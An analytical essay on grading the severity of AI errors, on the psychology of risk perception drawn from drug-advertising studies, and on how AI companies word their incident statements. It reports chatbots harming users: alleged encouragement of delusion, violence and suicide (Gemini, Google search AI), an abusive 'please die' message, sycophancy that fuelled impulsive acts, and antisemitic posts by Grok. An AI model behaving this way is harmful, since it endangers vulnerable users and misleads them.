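All of these results depend on somebody's judgement of how bad an error is. In GDPval, two experts agreed on which piece of work was better 71 percent of the time. That is tolerable for comparing models, but a few grading mistakes can greatly inflate a small class. If graders wrongly put one in 100 harmless failures in the catastrophic class, and that class made up 3 percent of all failures, about a third of it would be mistakes.

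Wang measured how closely raters agreed on severity. Three people rated 519 answers, and the reliability of a single person's rating was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging all three raised it to 0.85, which is good. The language models that did most of the rating were less consistent, at 0.37 for one and 0.55 for the average of two. In a pilot with 100 answers, they flagged every answer that a human rater considered severe, but they flagged roughly five times as many answers as the human did. Wang's counts per million are therefore almost certainly too high. Comparisons between models are more reliable but can still be skewed, since the share of moderate ratings that were too harsh ranged from 15 to 55 percent depending on the model.

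Finer scales do not necessarily help, because which model looks more dangerous can depend on distinctions that people struggle to make. Wang's scale has nine levels, but the human rater in the pilot could reliably tell only six apart. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the ranking of models by slope changed almost completely, with a correlation of only 0.16 between the old order and the new.

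Physicians agree fairly well when they rate specific actions for a specific patient. In NOHARM, the three ratings fell within two points of each other on a nine-point scale for 95.5 percent of the actions that the panel considered clearly appropriate or inappropriate. The first version counted an error as severe only if all three raters did, and otherwise moved it down a class, which keeps the severe count low. To compute an overall score, Wu and colleagues now weight mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable at nearby values, but that stability doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

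Graders can also agree with each other and be wrong. Cortico's earlier benchmark took its severity labels from a public dataset that gives every patient with the same condition the same severity. Anaemia counted as benign, even in a patient on blood thinners with black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. Cortico checked the labels against medical literature and found that 37 of 142 were wrong. After it rewrote the rules, the old leaderboard's top two models fell to ninth and nineteenth.

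The new labels also have a weakness, because some of the models being ranked helped make them. According to Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra wrote the reference answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped code the rules. All three are among the top four models in the ranking. They may be the best at both jobs, but a model could also score well because it makes the same mistakes as the reference answers. A check by clinicians is under way. Cortico Health Technologies also set aside cases whose correct label was unclear, and an audit found that models gave unsafe answers to 27 percent of those, compared with about 15 percent of the cases it kept. The published miss rates are therefore probably too low for complicated patients.

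Agreement among graders doesn't establish what their ratings measure. Wang calls any error rated 3 or higher catastrophic. A 3 can mean naming the wrong person in connection with a historical event, and a 4 means inventing a substantial part of the answer, such as a book that does not exist. These levels measure how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it could do. An answer that names a real drug but gives the wrong dose might get only a 2 or 2.5, although it could kill someone. In NOHARM, raters judged only medical harm to the patient. A "catastrophic" rate from one test therefore can't be compared with a "severe" rate from another, and a company that quotes either should include the definition.

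### From potential harm to actual harm

Even a perfectly graded test would measure only potential harm. A model's recommendation of a dangerous drug in NOHARM would harm a patient only if a doctor accepted the advice, the patient took the drug and the feared reaction occurred. The study measures none of these steps. Wu and colleagues say that their harm rates describe the selected cases and should not be read as rates of real clinical events. The cases were also "slightly perplexing" by design, because a doctor had thought each one worth sending to a specialist, so a model may do better on ordinary complaints.

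Actual harm could be much rarer than potential harm if doctors catch most bad advice. Doctors in the randomised study often ignored the model's good suggestions, which gives some reason to expect that they would overrule a model. But omissions are harder to catch than bad recommendations, because the doctor has to notice what is missing. Wu and colleagues also warn that people check models less as they become more accurate, so the remaining errors are more likely to reach a patient. Halving the rate of severe errors might then reduce harm by less than half.

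People who consult a chatbot at home don't have a doctor to catch its mistakes. They may also describe their symptoms less completely than a physician writing to a colleague would. The researchers sometimes added missing details to the NOHARM cases, which probably helped the models. The test results could therefore understate the danger to people at home.

None of these tests covers a long conversation, either. GDPval's tasks, Wang's questions and the cases in both medical benchmarks consist of one request and one response. But the Gavalas family's lawsuit alleges that a user's delusions grew over many exchanges with Gemini. A grader who saw any one of Gemini's replies on its own might have rated its error as minor or found no error.

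## Experiments on how people judge mixed harms and small probabilities

Even when a company grades its errors by severity, the public can misjudge an accurate description of them. Most of the relevant experiments come from medicine, where drug labels have long listed headaches alongside liver damage. These experiments suggest that people who read about a grave harm together with minor ones often judge the whole to be less serious than people who read about the grave harm alone. This is a form of the dilution effect.

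Early studies of the effect used irrelevant information. Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* describes one by Henry Zukier, in which people estimated two students' grades. Tim and Tom both studied for about 31 hours a week outside class, but the description of Tom added that he had three siblings, visited his grandparents every three months and sometimes played pool. People expected Tim to have the better grades.

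### Adding minor harms to grave ones

In the United States, drug companies can advertise prescription medicines to the public but must disclose side effects, so one commercial may mention both stroke and dry mouth. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments, with 3,059 people in total, on how the minor side effects affect people's judgement of the whole list.

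In the first experiment, half the participants heard a real 78-second commercial for Cymbalta, an antidepressant. The other half heard a version three seconds shorter, which left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Everyone then rated how serious and harmful the side effects were on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who heard about more side effects gave lower ratings. The same happened with a print advertisement, a one-page fact box, a written advertisement that put the side effects between the benefits, and a bare list for an invented sleeping pill called Xylopinol.

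| Drug | People | Severity rating, full list | Severity rating, major effects only | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta (audio) | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta (print) | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| Abilify (fact box) | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.37 |
| Concerta (text) | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol (list) | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

When Sivanathan and Kakkar pooled these results with those of another experiment, the difference was 0.285 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.20 to 0.37. The effect is reliable but small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw only the major effects would give the higher rating about 58 percent of the time. People who saw Xylopinol's full list still rated it 5.5 out of 7, so mentioning dry mouth did not make liver damage seem trivial.

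The usual explanation is that people average the severity of side effects when they ought to add it. Xylopinol's major side effects were memory loss, depression, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts, and its minor ones were headache and dry mouth. Suppose a reader scores the major effects at 8, 8, 9 and 9 out of 10, and the minor ones at 2 and 1. Including the minor effects raises the total from 34 to 37 but lowers the average from 8.5 to 6.2, so a reader who adds will think the full list is worse than the major effects alone, while a reader who averages will think it is better. The drop in the actual experiment was much smaller, which suggests that people give the minor effects less weight but don't ignore them.

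The same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical System B, which made 10 grave errors and 9,990 trivial ones. If a grave error counts as 1,000 units of harm and a trivial one as 1, the grave errors average 1,000 units each. Including the trivial errors lowers the average to about 2, even though it increases the total harm.

In the Cymbalta experiment, people who heard the full commercial recalled more of the major side effects (3.2 on average) than people who heard the short one (2.8). This counts against the explanation that a longer list tires people and makes them miss the serious items. People who recalled more major effects rated the drug's side effects as more severe if they had heard the short commercial, but not if they had heard the full one. Sivanathan and Kakkar also found no significant difference between listing the minor effects first and listing them last.

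A lower rating isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Someone asked how serious a drug's side effects are might reasonably rate the typical one, and including headaches does make the typical side effect milder. But four of the experiments also asked about the overall risk of using the drug, and one asked how safe it would be to take. People who saw the full list gave more reassuring answers to these questions too, even though causing headaches as well doesn't make a drug safer.

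The experiments compare two groups with each other, not with a correct rating, so they show that mentioning minor side effects lowers the rating but not that the lower rating is too low. If people start out too frightened of a drug, dilution might make their ratings more accurate.

It's also unclear whether dilution changes what people do. Sivanathan and Kakkar asked how attractive each drug was, including how likely people would be to buy it. They found no significant direct effect of the full list on attractiveness, but they did find an indirect one. The full list lowered severity ratings, and people who gave lower severity ratings tended to find the drug more attractive. But each person gave both ratings at about the same time, so liking a drug could instead have led people to rate its side effects as less severe. In Scientific American, Sivanathan and Kakkar go further than this evidence,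 stating that the lower ratings "led consumers to prefer the drug more".

The Xylopinol experiment included a third group, who saw the full list with the major side effects in large, bold red type. Their average rating of the drug was 5.84, almost exactly the same as that of the group who saw only the major effects. Sivanathan and Kakkar think the red type led readers to give the major effects more weight. In the averaging example, tripling the weight of each major effect raises the average from 6.2 to 7.5. But the red type might simply have alarmed people. The experiment would have needed a fourth group, shown only the major effects in red, to separate the two explanations.

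### Replications and a partial failure

Other researchers have also found dilution, including outside drug advertisements. In *Risk (Mis)Perception*, Khan and Kupor (2017) found that a drug that may cause seizures seems less threatening when it may also cause congestion and fatigue. They also found that a travel insurance policy that covers serious injury is less attractive when it covers minor ailments as well, although it pays out in more situations.

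Adding an unlikely harm has a similar effect to adding a mild one. Mourali and Yang (2023), in *Misperception of Multiple Risks in Medical Decision-Making*, ran eight studies with 5,152 people. In a design from their slides, *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, one group considered a drug with a 30 percent chance of abdominal cramps, and another considered a drug with the same chance of cramps plus a 1 percent chance of blurred vision. If the side effects are independent, the chance of having at least one rises from 30 to 30.7 percent. Yet people tend to judge the second kind of drug less risky and are more willing to take it. Mourali and Yang propose that people convert the numbers into categories like "high" and "low" and then average the categories.

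If this carries over to AI, a company that adds a very unlikely catastrophic output to a list of common errors might make the list look less worrying. That is a guess, because Mourali and Yang varied how likely the harms were, not how severe. They also found that the effect disappears when one of the side effects is extremely likely, when the task requires people to use the exact numbers, or when a graph stacks the risks so that readers can see them add up.

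The most realistic test of shorter lists gave a mixed result. In *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure* (2018), 1,500 people with depression, insomnia or high cholesterol watched a television advertisement for a drug. Some saw the original statement of its risks, and others saw one limited to risks that were serious or that a patient could act on. The type of statement affected how severe the risks seemed to people with depression, but had no significant effect on perceived severity in the other two groups, which had 500 people each. The shorter statement also improved people's memory of the risks, whereas in the Cymbalta experiment the longer list was associated with better recall. The results may differ partly because these viewers had the condition the drug treats. Sivanathan and Kakkar recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks,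 and most of them probably did not need the drug.

Regulators and campaigners have disagreed about two obvious remedies. By October 2017, the Food and Drug Administration was considering letting broadcast advertisements mention only the severe, serious or actionable risks, with a note that there were others (Mezher, 2017, *DTC Drug Ads*). Public Citizen, a US consumer group, wanted advertisements to keep disclosing every required risk but to make the grave ones more prominent. The red type result suggests that this could work, as does *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites*, which found that more prominent risk information made the side effects of an acid reflux drug seem more serious.

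An AI company that publishes a count for each severity class will face the same choice. A table with 4,995 trivial errors and 20 grave ones is also a mixed list, and some readers will judge it by the average severity of its errors. The company could put the 20 grave errors in their own section at the top.

### What readers take "rare" to mean

Companies often give no number. When OpenAI calls conversations that raise serious mental health concerns "extremely rare", readers have to supply a figure themselves, and the figure they choose depends on what the word describes. Fischer and Jungermann (1996) raised this problem in the title of their paper, *Rarely occurring headaches and rarely occurring blindness: is rarely=rarely?* Most people know that headaches are common and blindness is not, so they have good reason to assume a lower number when "rarely" refers to blindness.

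Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when describing the chance of various conditions. According to *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, the conditions included warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, and the doctor used the same words for each, such as "slight chance". People's answers depended on how common they thought the condition was and how bad it was. The same article describes an experiment on the chance of catching malaria on a trip. People chose stronger words for the chance when the destination was Calcutta than when it was Honolulu, and later remembered the number as higher.

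Readers who are told that "mistakes are rare" can't adjust for severity because they don't know which mistakes are meant. They will probably think of errors they have seen, such as a wrong date or an invented book title, and interpret "rare" accordingly.

European drug leaflets provide the best evidence of how far off people's probability estimates can be, because the leaflets' frequency words have official definitions. "Very common" means more than one patient in 10, "rare" means between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and "very rare" means fewer than one in 10,000. In four studies of more than 750 people, *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) found that these words led to "gross overestimation of risk". The review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reports on 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol.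 Those who read that a side effect was "rare" estimated its probability at 18 percent on average, at least 180 times the official figure. Those who read a number estimated it at 2.1 percent, which was still far too high. A meta-analysis of ten comparisons, *Words or numbers?*, also found that people think side effects are more likely when they read words instead of numbers.

People also use the words differently from the officials who defined them. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, only 24 percent of participants chose "rare", the European scheme's term, for a side effect that occurs in one patient in 4,000, while 34 percent chose "uncommon". Better definitions may not help much. In *An appropriate verbal probability lexicon for communicating surgical risks is unlikely to exist*, Harris, Tran and colleagues found that ear, nose and throat surgeons also differed considerably in how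 they used such words, though they preferred them to numbers.

This is awkward for critics of AI companies, because if readers of a company statement behave like readers of drug leaflets, the word "rare" will make them overestimate how often a grave failure happens. A company with a tiny failure rate would then reassure people more by publishing the rate than by calling failures rare. The situations differ, though, because a leaflet names the side effect and its reader is about to take the drug. A person reading about a stranger's chatbot may not think about their own chances.

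Calling a harm "rare" may still mislead people about its severity. In the Australian focus groups described in *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, people used "likelihood" and "severity" interchangeably. One participant, reading that 97 percent of patients would not experience a side effect, asked, "Why would this one be a very serious side effect?" One person took "very serious" side effects to be likely, while others took them to be unlikely. A few remarks in a focus group can't show how common this confusion is, but it would make describing catastrophic AI outputs as ordinary imperfection more misleading. Someone who takes "rare" to mean "mild" would hear a true statement that such outputs are rare and wrongly conclude that they do little harm.

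### Percentages, counts and denominators

Numbers convey risk better than words, but their format also matters. The same rate can be written as one in 10,000, 0.01 percent or 100,000 out of a billion. Counts of people, such as "3 in 100", have modest advantages. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* cites two small randomised experiments suggesting that some readers are more accurate with counts than with percentages. In another study, of 187 people, counts gave better estimates than words for two of four side effects and lowered the perceived risk.

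Counts can also mislead, because people notice the number harmed and pay too little attention to the total it came from. Psychologists call this denominator neglect. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice as high.

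Both a company and its critics can take advantage of denominator neglect. If a chatbot handles a billion messages a day and fails gravely in one out of every million, it produces a thousand grave failures a day. The company will tend to quote the rate, while critics will prefer the daily count. Denominator neglect is likely to make readers find the count much more alarming, even though both figures describe the same failures. The fairest option is to give both, along with the total number of messages.

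### When people overreact to grave harms

In the experiments described so far, people mostly reacted somewhat less strongly to grave harms when they appeared in a list or were presented with a percentage. Other research finds that people often overreact to grave harms. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) recounts early studies by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, which found that dread strongly influences how people perceive and accept a wide range of hazards. People may also use the feeling as a shortcut, judging how large a risk nuclear energy poses by how they feel about it.

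Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called availability. This usually works because common events are easier to recall, but a dramatic event can be easy to recall without being common. A reader who has seen three news stories about deaths linked to chatbots may instantly think of them, but not of the hundreds of millions of people who used a chatbot that week without incident.

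Strong emotion can also make people focus on how terrible an outcome would be and respond almost as strongly to a tiny chance of it as to a substantial one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. In 1995, for example, British officials warned that some newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots, an increase of about one in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed.

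In the focus groups in *Patient information leaflets*, the most common emotional response to the leaflets was fear. Most participants wanted the leaflets to list only common side effects, and one said that mentioning rare ones was "merely upsetting". An AI company could offer the same reason for not disclosing its catastrophic outputs prominently. But the side effects these patients wanted to leave out could include the most serious ones, which might change someone's decision about taking the drug even if they were unlikely.

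People can react strongly to a single accident without misjudging its probability. Slovic argued that some accidents have signal value, meaning that people take them as evidence about what else might go wrong. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm because people understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause a great deal if it suggests that the operators don't understand their own technology. Similarly, someone who hears that a chatbot may have contributed to a death might conclude that its developer can't predict what the system will do. That could be reasonable even if such deaths are extremely rare.

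Whether dilution or overreaction occurs probably depends on how the grave case reaches readers. Suppose a chatbot advises someone with chest pain to wait until Monday. If a newspaper puts the case on its front page, with the patient's name and photograph, it may be the only thing readers remember about chatbots, and they may start to think such advice is common. If the developer mentions the same kind of failure in a long list of known limitations, between outdated facts and clumsy phrasing, readers may barely notice it. The red type experiment fits this account, since participants judged the same six side effects as more or less severe depending on which of them stood out.

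The same person can make both errors, because overreaction often concerns how frequent a harm is, while dilution concerns how serious a whole set of harms is. Someone might greatly overestimate the number of deaths linked to chatbots and still find a developer's list of failures fairly mild. Exaggerating in the other direction is therefore a bad way to correct either error. Readers need the rate of harm to correct overreaction, and they need the grave harms to stand out from the rest to correct dilution.

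### Warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes

In AI experiments, the closest thing to ordinary-imperfection framing is the standing disclaimer. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one on 186 medical students. Each student chose between two possible diagnoses in three ambiguous cases, then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other diagnosis. Some students also saw a prominent warning that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the warning changed 15.9 percent of their diagnoses, and those who did not see it changed 15.3 percent.

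The title slightly overstates what the trial can support. The trial's margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a student changing a diagnosis. The students also gave the AI's advice only about half as much weight as people typically give to advice in such experiments, which left little room for a warning to make them more cautious. And because the cases fitted both diagnoses, the trial couldn't show whether a warning helps people catch an actual mistake.

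In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges about health problems, including five with advice they had labelled inaccurate. Participants trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less than the rest on a seven-point scale, but they weren't consistently better at spotting errors when the stakes were higher. About 77 percent disagreed that the bad advice on heartburn was accurate, and 71 percent did so for a child with a high fever. Only 42 percent did so for chest pain and for a headache with disturbed vision, both of which are potentially urgent.

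Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The study can't show why, because the exchanges with disclaimers also differed in accuracy and tone, and the disclaimers varied in wording. No clinician checked the accuracy labels.

Patients in an earlier study had similar trouble. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, doctors flagged 16 of 100 ChatGPT answers as potentially harmful, though all but one of the 16 were flagged by only one doctor out of three. Patients rated the flagged answers as just as useful as the others, while doctors rated them much lower. The warning "Check important info" relies on people recognising which answers most need checking, which they often can't do with medical advice.

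A disclaimer might increase trust by making the system look honest. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that some people took a warning about inaccuracy as a sign that the AI knew its limits, and one of them said this increased their confidence. The evidence is thin, since it comes from written comments in a survey of 52 people. Changing the disclaimer's position had no statistically significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the version rated highest, so it's hard to know what the question was measuring.

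Repetition could weaken a disclaimer further. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment that attached the same reminder to every piece of advice from a language model. The researchers acknowledge that the reminder's effect may not last with long-term chatbot use. ChatGPT's users see its warning in every conversation, even trivial ones, so they have little reason to treat it as information about danger.

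These disclaimers all come before or alongside an answer, whereas a company replies to a death after the public already knows that something went wrong. Research on how people respond to known AI errors has mostly examined features of the error other than its severity. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied whether an AI tool failed on easy or hard tasks. This changed how well people expected the tool to perform but had no significant effect on how much they relied on it. Difficulty is separate from severity, since a tool can fail at an easy task without hurting anybody. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) groups existing experiments by whether they measure people's scepticism, their checking of answers or their reliance on them, and has no category for how serious people think an error is.

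### How far the drug findings apply to AI

The drug experiments apply only loosely to a sentence such as "AI models are not perfect", because dilution requires a grave harm and a minor one to appear together, and this sentence mentions neither. Most readers of Google's sentence about Gemini already knew that a man had died, and the sentence listed no minor errors to dilute that fact. The findings apply more directly to documents that list serious and minor failures together, such as a safety page that covers wrong dates, rude replies and dangerous medical advice.

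They don't apply well to a single error rate either, but for a different reason. Someone who reads the full Xylopinol list can give more weight to the words "severe liver issues", especially if they are in red, but someone who reads only that a chatbot is wrong 1 percent of the time can't give the grave errors more weight, because the percentage combines them with the rest.

Nobody appears to have tested ordinary-imperfection framing directly. A basic experiment would compare a company's "not perfect" reply with a plain statement of the severity class and the rate, and check for all four ways of being misled. Half the participants should read about the failure in a news story and half as one item in a list, since the effect may well exist in only one of those settings. Some participants should get no reply, because otherwise a difference could come from the severity label alarming people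 rather than the company's words reassuring them.

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the pooled one in the drug studies. Denecke and Gabarron recruited their 115 participants online in two days, for 1,500 Swiss francs.

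## What companies say after a serious incident

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence is the wording of incident statements, which are what companies say publicly after a particular harmful event. The wording can't show what readers came to believe, but it does show what information they had. Six questions cover most of what a reader would need to know:

1. **Harm.** Does the company say what happened to the person?
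2. **Severity.** Does it say how bad that was, ideally with a named severity class?
3. **Rate.** Does it say how often this happens, with a denominator?
4. **Cause.** Does it explain what went wrong?
5. **Separation.** Does it distinguish this failure from lesser ones?
6. **Remedy.** Does it commit to a change aimed at this class of failure?

A company that answers none of these has told a half-truth only if it also reassures people.

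The statements below are a few selected responses to widely reported incidents, so they can't show how often companies describe serious failures as ordinary imperfections. Measuring that would require defining a set of incidents in advance and collecting every company's response, including the unremarkable ones.

### Google's statement on the Gavalas lawsuit

Jonathan Gavalas, 36, began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel planning. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports his family's allegations that the chatbot's tone changed after he started using its voice version, Gemini Live, and that it adopted a persona he had never requested. They say he came to believe that Gemini was a conscious being held captive and that he had to free it. They allege that it sent him, armed, to intercept a truck near Miami's airport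 and leave no witnesses, but no truck came. They allege that it then encouraged him to take his own life, and he died on October 2.

Google published its seven-sentence statement on the day the family sued. In the first two sentences, the company sends its sympathies and says that it is reviewing the claims. Google refers to the lawsuit but never mentions that anyone died. It mentions self-harm twice, both times to describe what it designed Gemini or its safeguards to do.

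The third sentence, about imperfection, uses "generally perform well" in place of a failure rate. That phrase is consistent with one failure in 20 conversations or one in 20 million. "These types of challenging conversations" narrows the subject a little, but it could cover anything from an argument about politics to a suicidal crisis.

Google did offer some evidence for its claim. Angelo (2026) reports in *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* that the statement links to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm. But *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports that Gavalas was using an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evaluation may be evidence that Google's models have become safer, but it can't show how often Gemini 2.5 Pro went wrong.

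Google's wording also varied. A spokesperson wrote in an email to Chow that "they're not perfect", referring to Google's own models. On its website, Google wrote that "AI models" are not perfect, which attributes the flaw to the whole industry's models. The difference may have been unintentional.

The fourth and fifth sentences describe Google's intentions. The company says it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that it built safeguards with advice from medical and mental health professionals. Even if all of this is true, the product could still have failed badly.

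Only the sixth sentence describes what happened. Google says that Gemini clarified that it was AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". The family alleges that no self-harm detection was triggered and no human intervened. Chow reports that their complaint also alleges 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google, none of which led the company to restrict his account. Parts of these accounts may be compatible if Gemini kept giving him the hotline and nothing else happened. The full chat logs would probably show whether that was the case.

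Even if that sentence is accurate, it is less reassuring than it sounds. By the family's account, Gavalas thought Gemini was a sentient AI, so telling him that it was AI would have left the delusion intact. If Gemini referred him to a hotline many times, there were many signs of danger, yet the conversations continued.

In the last sentence, Google promises to "continue to improve our safeguards" but doesn't say which safeguards, by when, or how anyone would know they had improved.

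### Why "not perfect" takes a side

Gavalas's family denies that Gemini fell short of what Google intended, as an imperfect product would. "This was not a malfunction", they write in the complaint, which Angelo quotes. They allege that Google designed Gemini to stay in character, make users emotionally dependent and treat their distress as material for a story. More reliable safeguards would be the remedy if Google is right, but if the family is right, Google would have to change the design that the safeguards are there to contain.

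There are other explanations. Google told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play. The family alleges that Gavalas asked Gemini in August whether they were role-playing and that it answered no. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, suggested to Chow that Gemini's memory, which Google had made automatic and persistent that August, might have contributed. She also said that guardrails seem to become more fragile as a conversation gets longer.

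Nobody has established any of these causes, and more than one could be right. The phrase "not perfect" doesn't identify any of them, though each would require a different repair, whether to how Gemini handles personas, to its memory, or to its response when a user seems to have lost track of what is real.

Edelson, the family's lawyer, went further than his comparison with a bad recipe and told O'Brien that Google's reply "just shows how insignificant these deaths are to these companies". The reply doesn't show that, because a cautious legal department could write the same bland sentence as an indifferent one. His narrower complaint, that a reply suited to a spoiled dinner is wrong for a death, is much harder to answer.

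Bloomberg Government quoted Google on the hotline, Gemini's design and the promise to improve, but left out the sentence about imperfection that he objected to. Its readers therefore missed the framing, but they also missed the closest Google came in the statement to admitting that something might have gone wrong. An experiment on incident statements should probably test the excerpts journalists use as well as the full text.

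Whether the family's claims concern the chatbot's design or its output is now central to the case. Google asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss it, arguing that the claims are really about what the chatbot wrote (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). Google also argues in the motion that chatbot outputs are not suitable targets for product liability claims (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)).

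The family responded in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" and that the First Amendment does not give anyone the right to sell a dangerously designed product (MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026)). The judge had not yet ruled, and the allegations remained untested.

### Excuses and justifications

Researchers who study organisations in crisis have names for most of these responses. In the best-known theory, the communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs distinguishes between denying a crisis, diminishing it and rebuilding trust through apology or compensation. Denial includes attacking the accuser and blaming someone else. An organisation can diminish a crisis with an excuse, which plays down its responsibility, or with a justification, which plays down the damage.

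Google's sentence is an excuse. Taken literally, it is about responsibility and cause, and the company never suggested that the harm was small. Edelson heard a justification, probably because people usually say "nobody's perfect" about small harms. The sentence affects a reader's sense of severity only through that association.

Coombs also groups crises by how much blame the public is likely to assign. People blame an organisation little for a natural disaster, somewhat more for a technical accident, and most for harm it could have prevented. He recommends excuses mainly for accidents at organisations with no history of similar crises. He recommends apology and compensation for preventable harm, or for an accident that follows earlier ones.

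By that standard, Google's excuse was defensible if the death resulted from a technical failure, as the company implied. The lawsuit was the first public one of its kind over Gemini. But Google already had some history of related claims, because two months earlier it and the start-up Character.AI had agreed to settle several suits by families of teenagers who had used Character.AI's chatbots. If the family is right about Gemini's design, the harm was preventable and an excuse was the wrong response.

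The theory is mostly about protecting an organisation's reputation, so a company can follow it closely and still leave the public badly informed. But Coombs puts the duty to tell people how to protect themselves ahead of reputation. Google's statement gives no such advice. It could have told families to worry if a relative spends days talking to a chatbot or starts to believe it is conscious.

OpenAI came closer to denial in its defence against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. According to Chow, the company argued that it was not liable and that Adam had "misused" ChatGPT. Many people will find this harsher than "not perfect", but it is at least a claim about cause that the parents can contest.

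### Other companies, other statements

Google had described a serious Gemini failure as an ordinary imperfection before. In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan asked the chatbot about the problems of ageing and received a message that he was a burden on society and should die. Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this one had violated its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. But the message frightened the student because its meaning was clear, and calling it nonsensical puts it in the same group as a garbled sentence.

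OpenAI was much more forthcoming in May 2025, after it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. In its longer account, the company said that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It said this was more than uncomfortable and raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health. OpenAI distinguished an annoying fault from a dangerous one, which Google did not do in either of its statements.

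OpenAI also explained that the update had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good. It promised to test for excessive agreeableness in future and to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch. It did not estimate how many people the update had affected or whether it had harmed any of them.

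xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was similarly specific that July, after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. The company apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed a change to the code around the model. For 16 hours, it said, this had made Grok prone to echoing users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI said that it had removed the code.

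But a detailed explanation may not prevent another failure. Two months earlier, xAI had blamed Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, and had promised stricter reviews. A company may also stop explaining itself. When reporters asked xAI in January 2026 about sexualised images that Grok had made of women and children, they received an automatic reply accusing the press of lying, which in Coombs's terms is an attack on the accuser. X later announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people.

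A company can also be specific after people have died. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in British Columbia. O'Brien reports that OpenAI said it had identified the killer's account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered alerting the police. It also said the killer had got around a ban by using a second account. These unflattering details show the public where OpenAI's precautions failed.

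Google's reply to a lawsuit in November 2026 was much shorter. The parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina, called Emma in the complaint, allege that AI features in Google's search engine drew her into a severe psychological crisis and helped her plan suicide. She was using a school-issued laptop. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with the chatbot. The school's monitoring software eventually raised an alert, and her parents stepped in.

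A Google spokesperson said the company was looking into the family's claims and took the matter "very seriously", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Google also argues that its AI features include safeguards against self-harm. One of the family's lawyers replied that the safeguards were obviously insufficient because Emma had been able to keep going back "over and over and over again".

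The same week, Google announced that it would disable some AI tools by default for students. According to BNN Bloomberg, those tools did not include the search features in the lawsuit.

The table applies the six questions to the statements that respond most directly to a chatbot's behaviour.

| Statement | Harm | Severity | Rate | Cause | Separation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, abusive message, 2024 | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
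| OpenAI, agreeable update, May 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gavalas suit, March 2026 | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Google, Emma's suit, November 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No |

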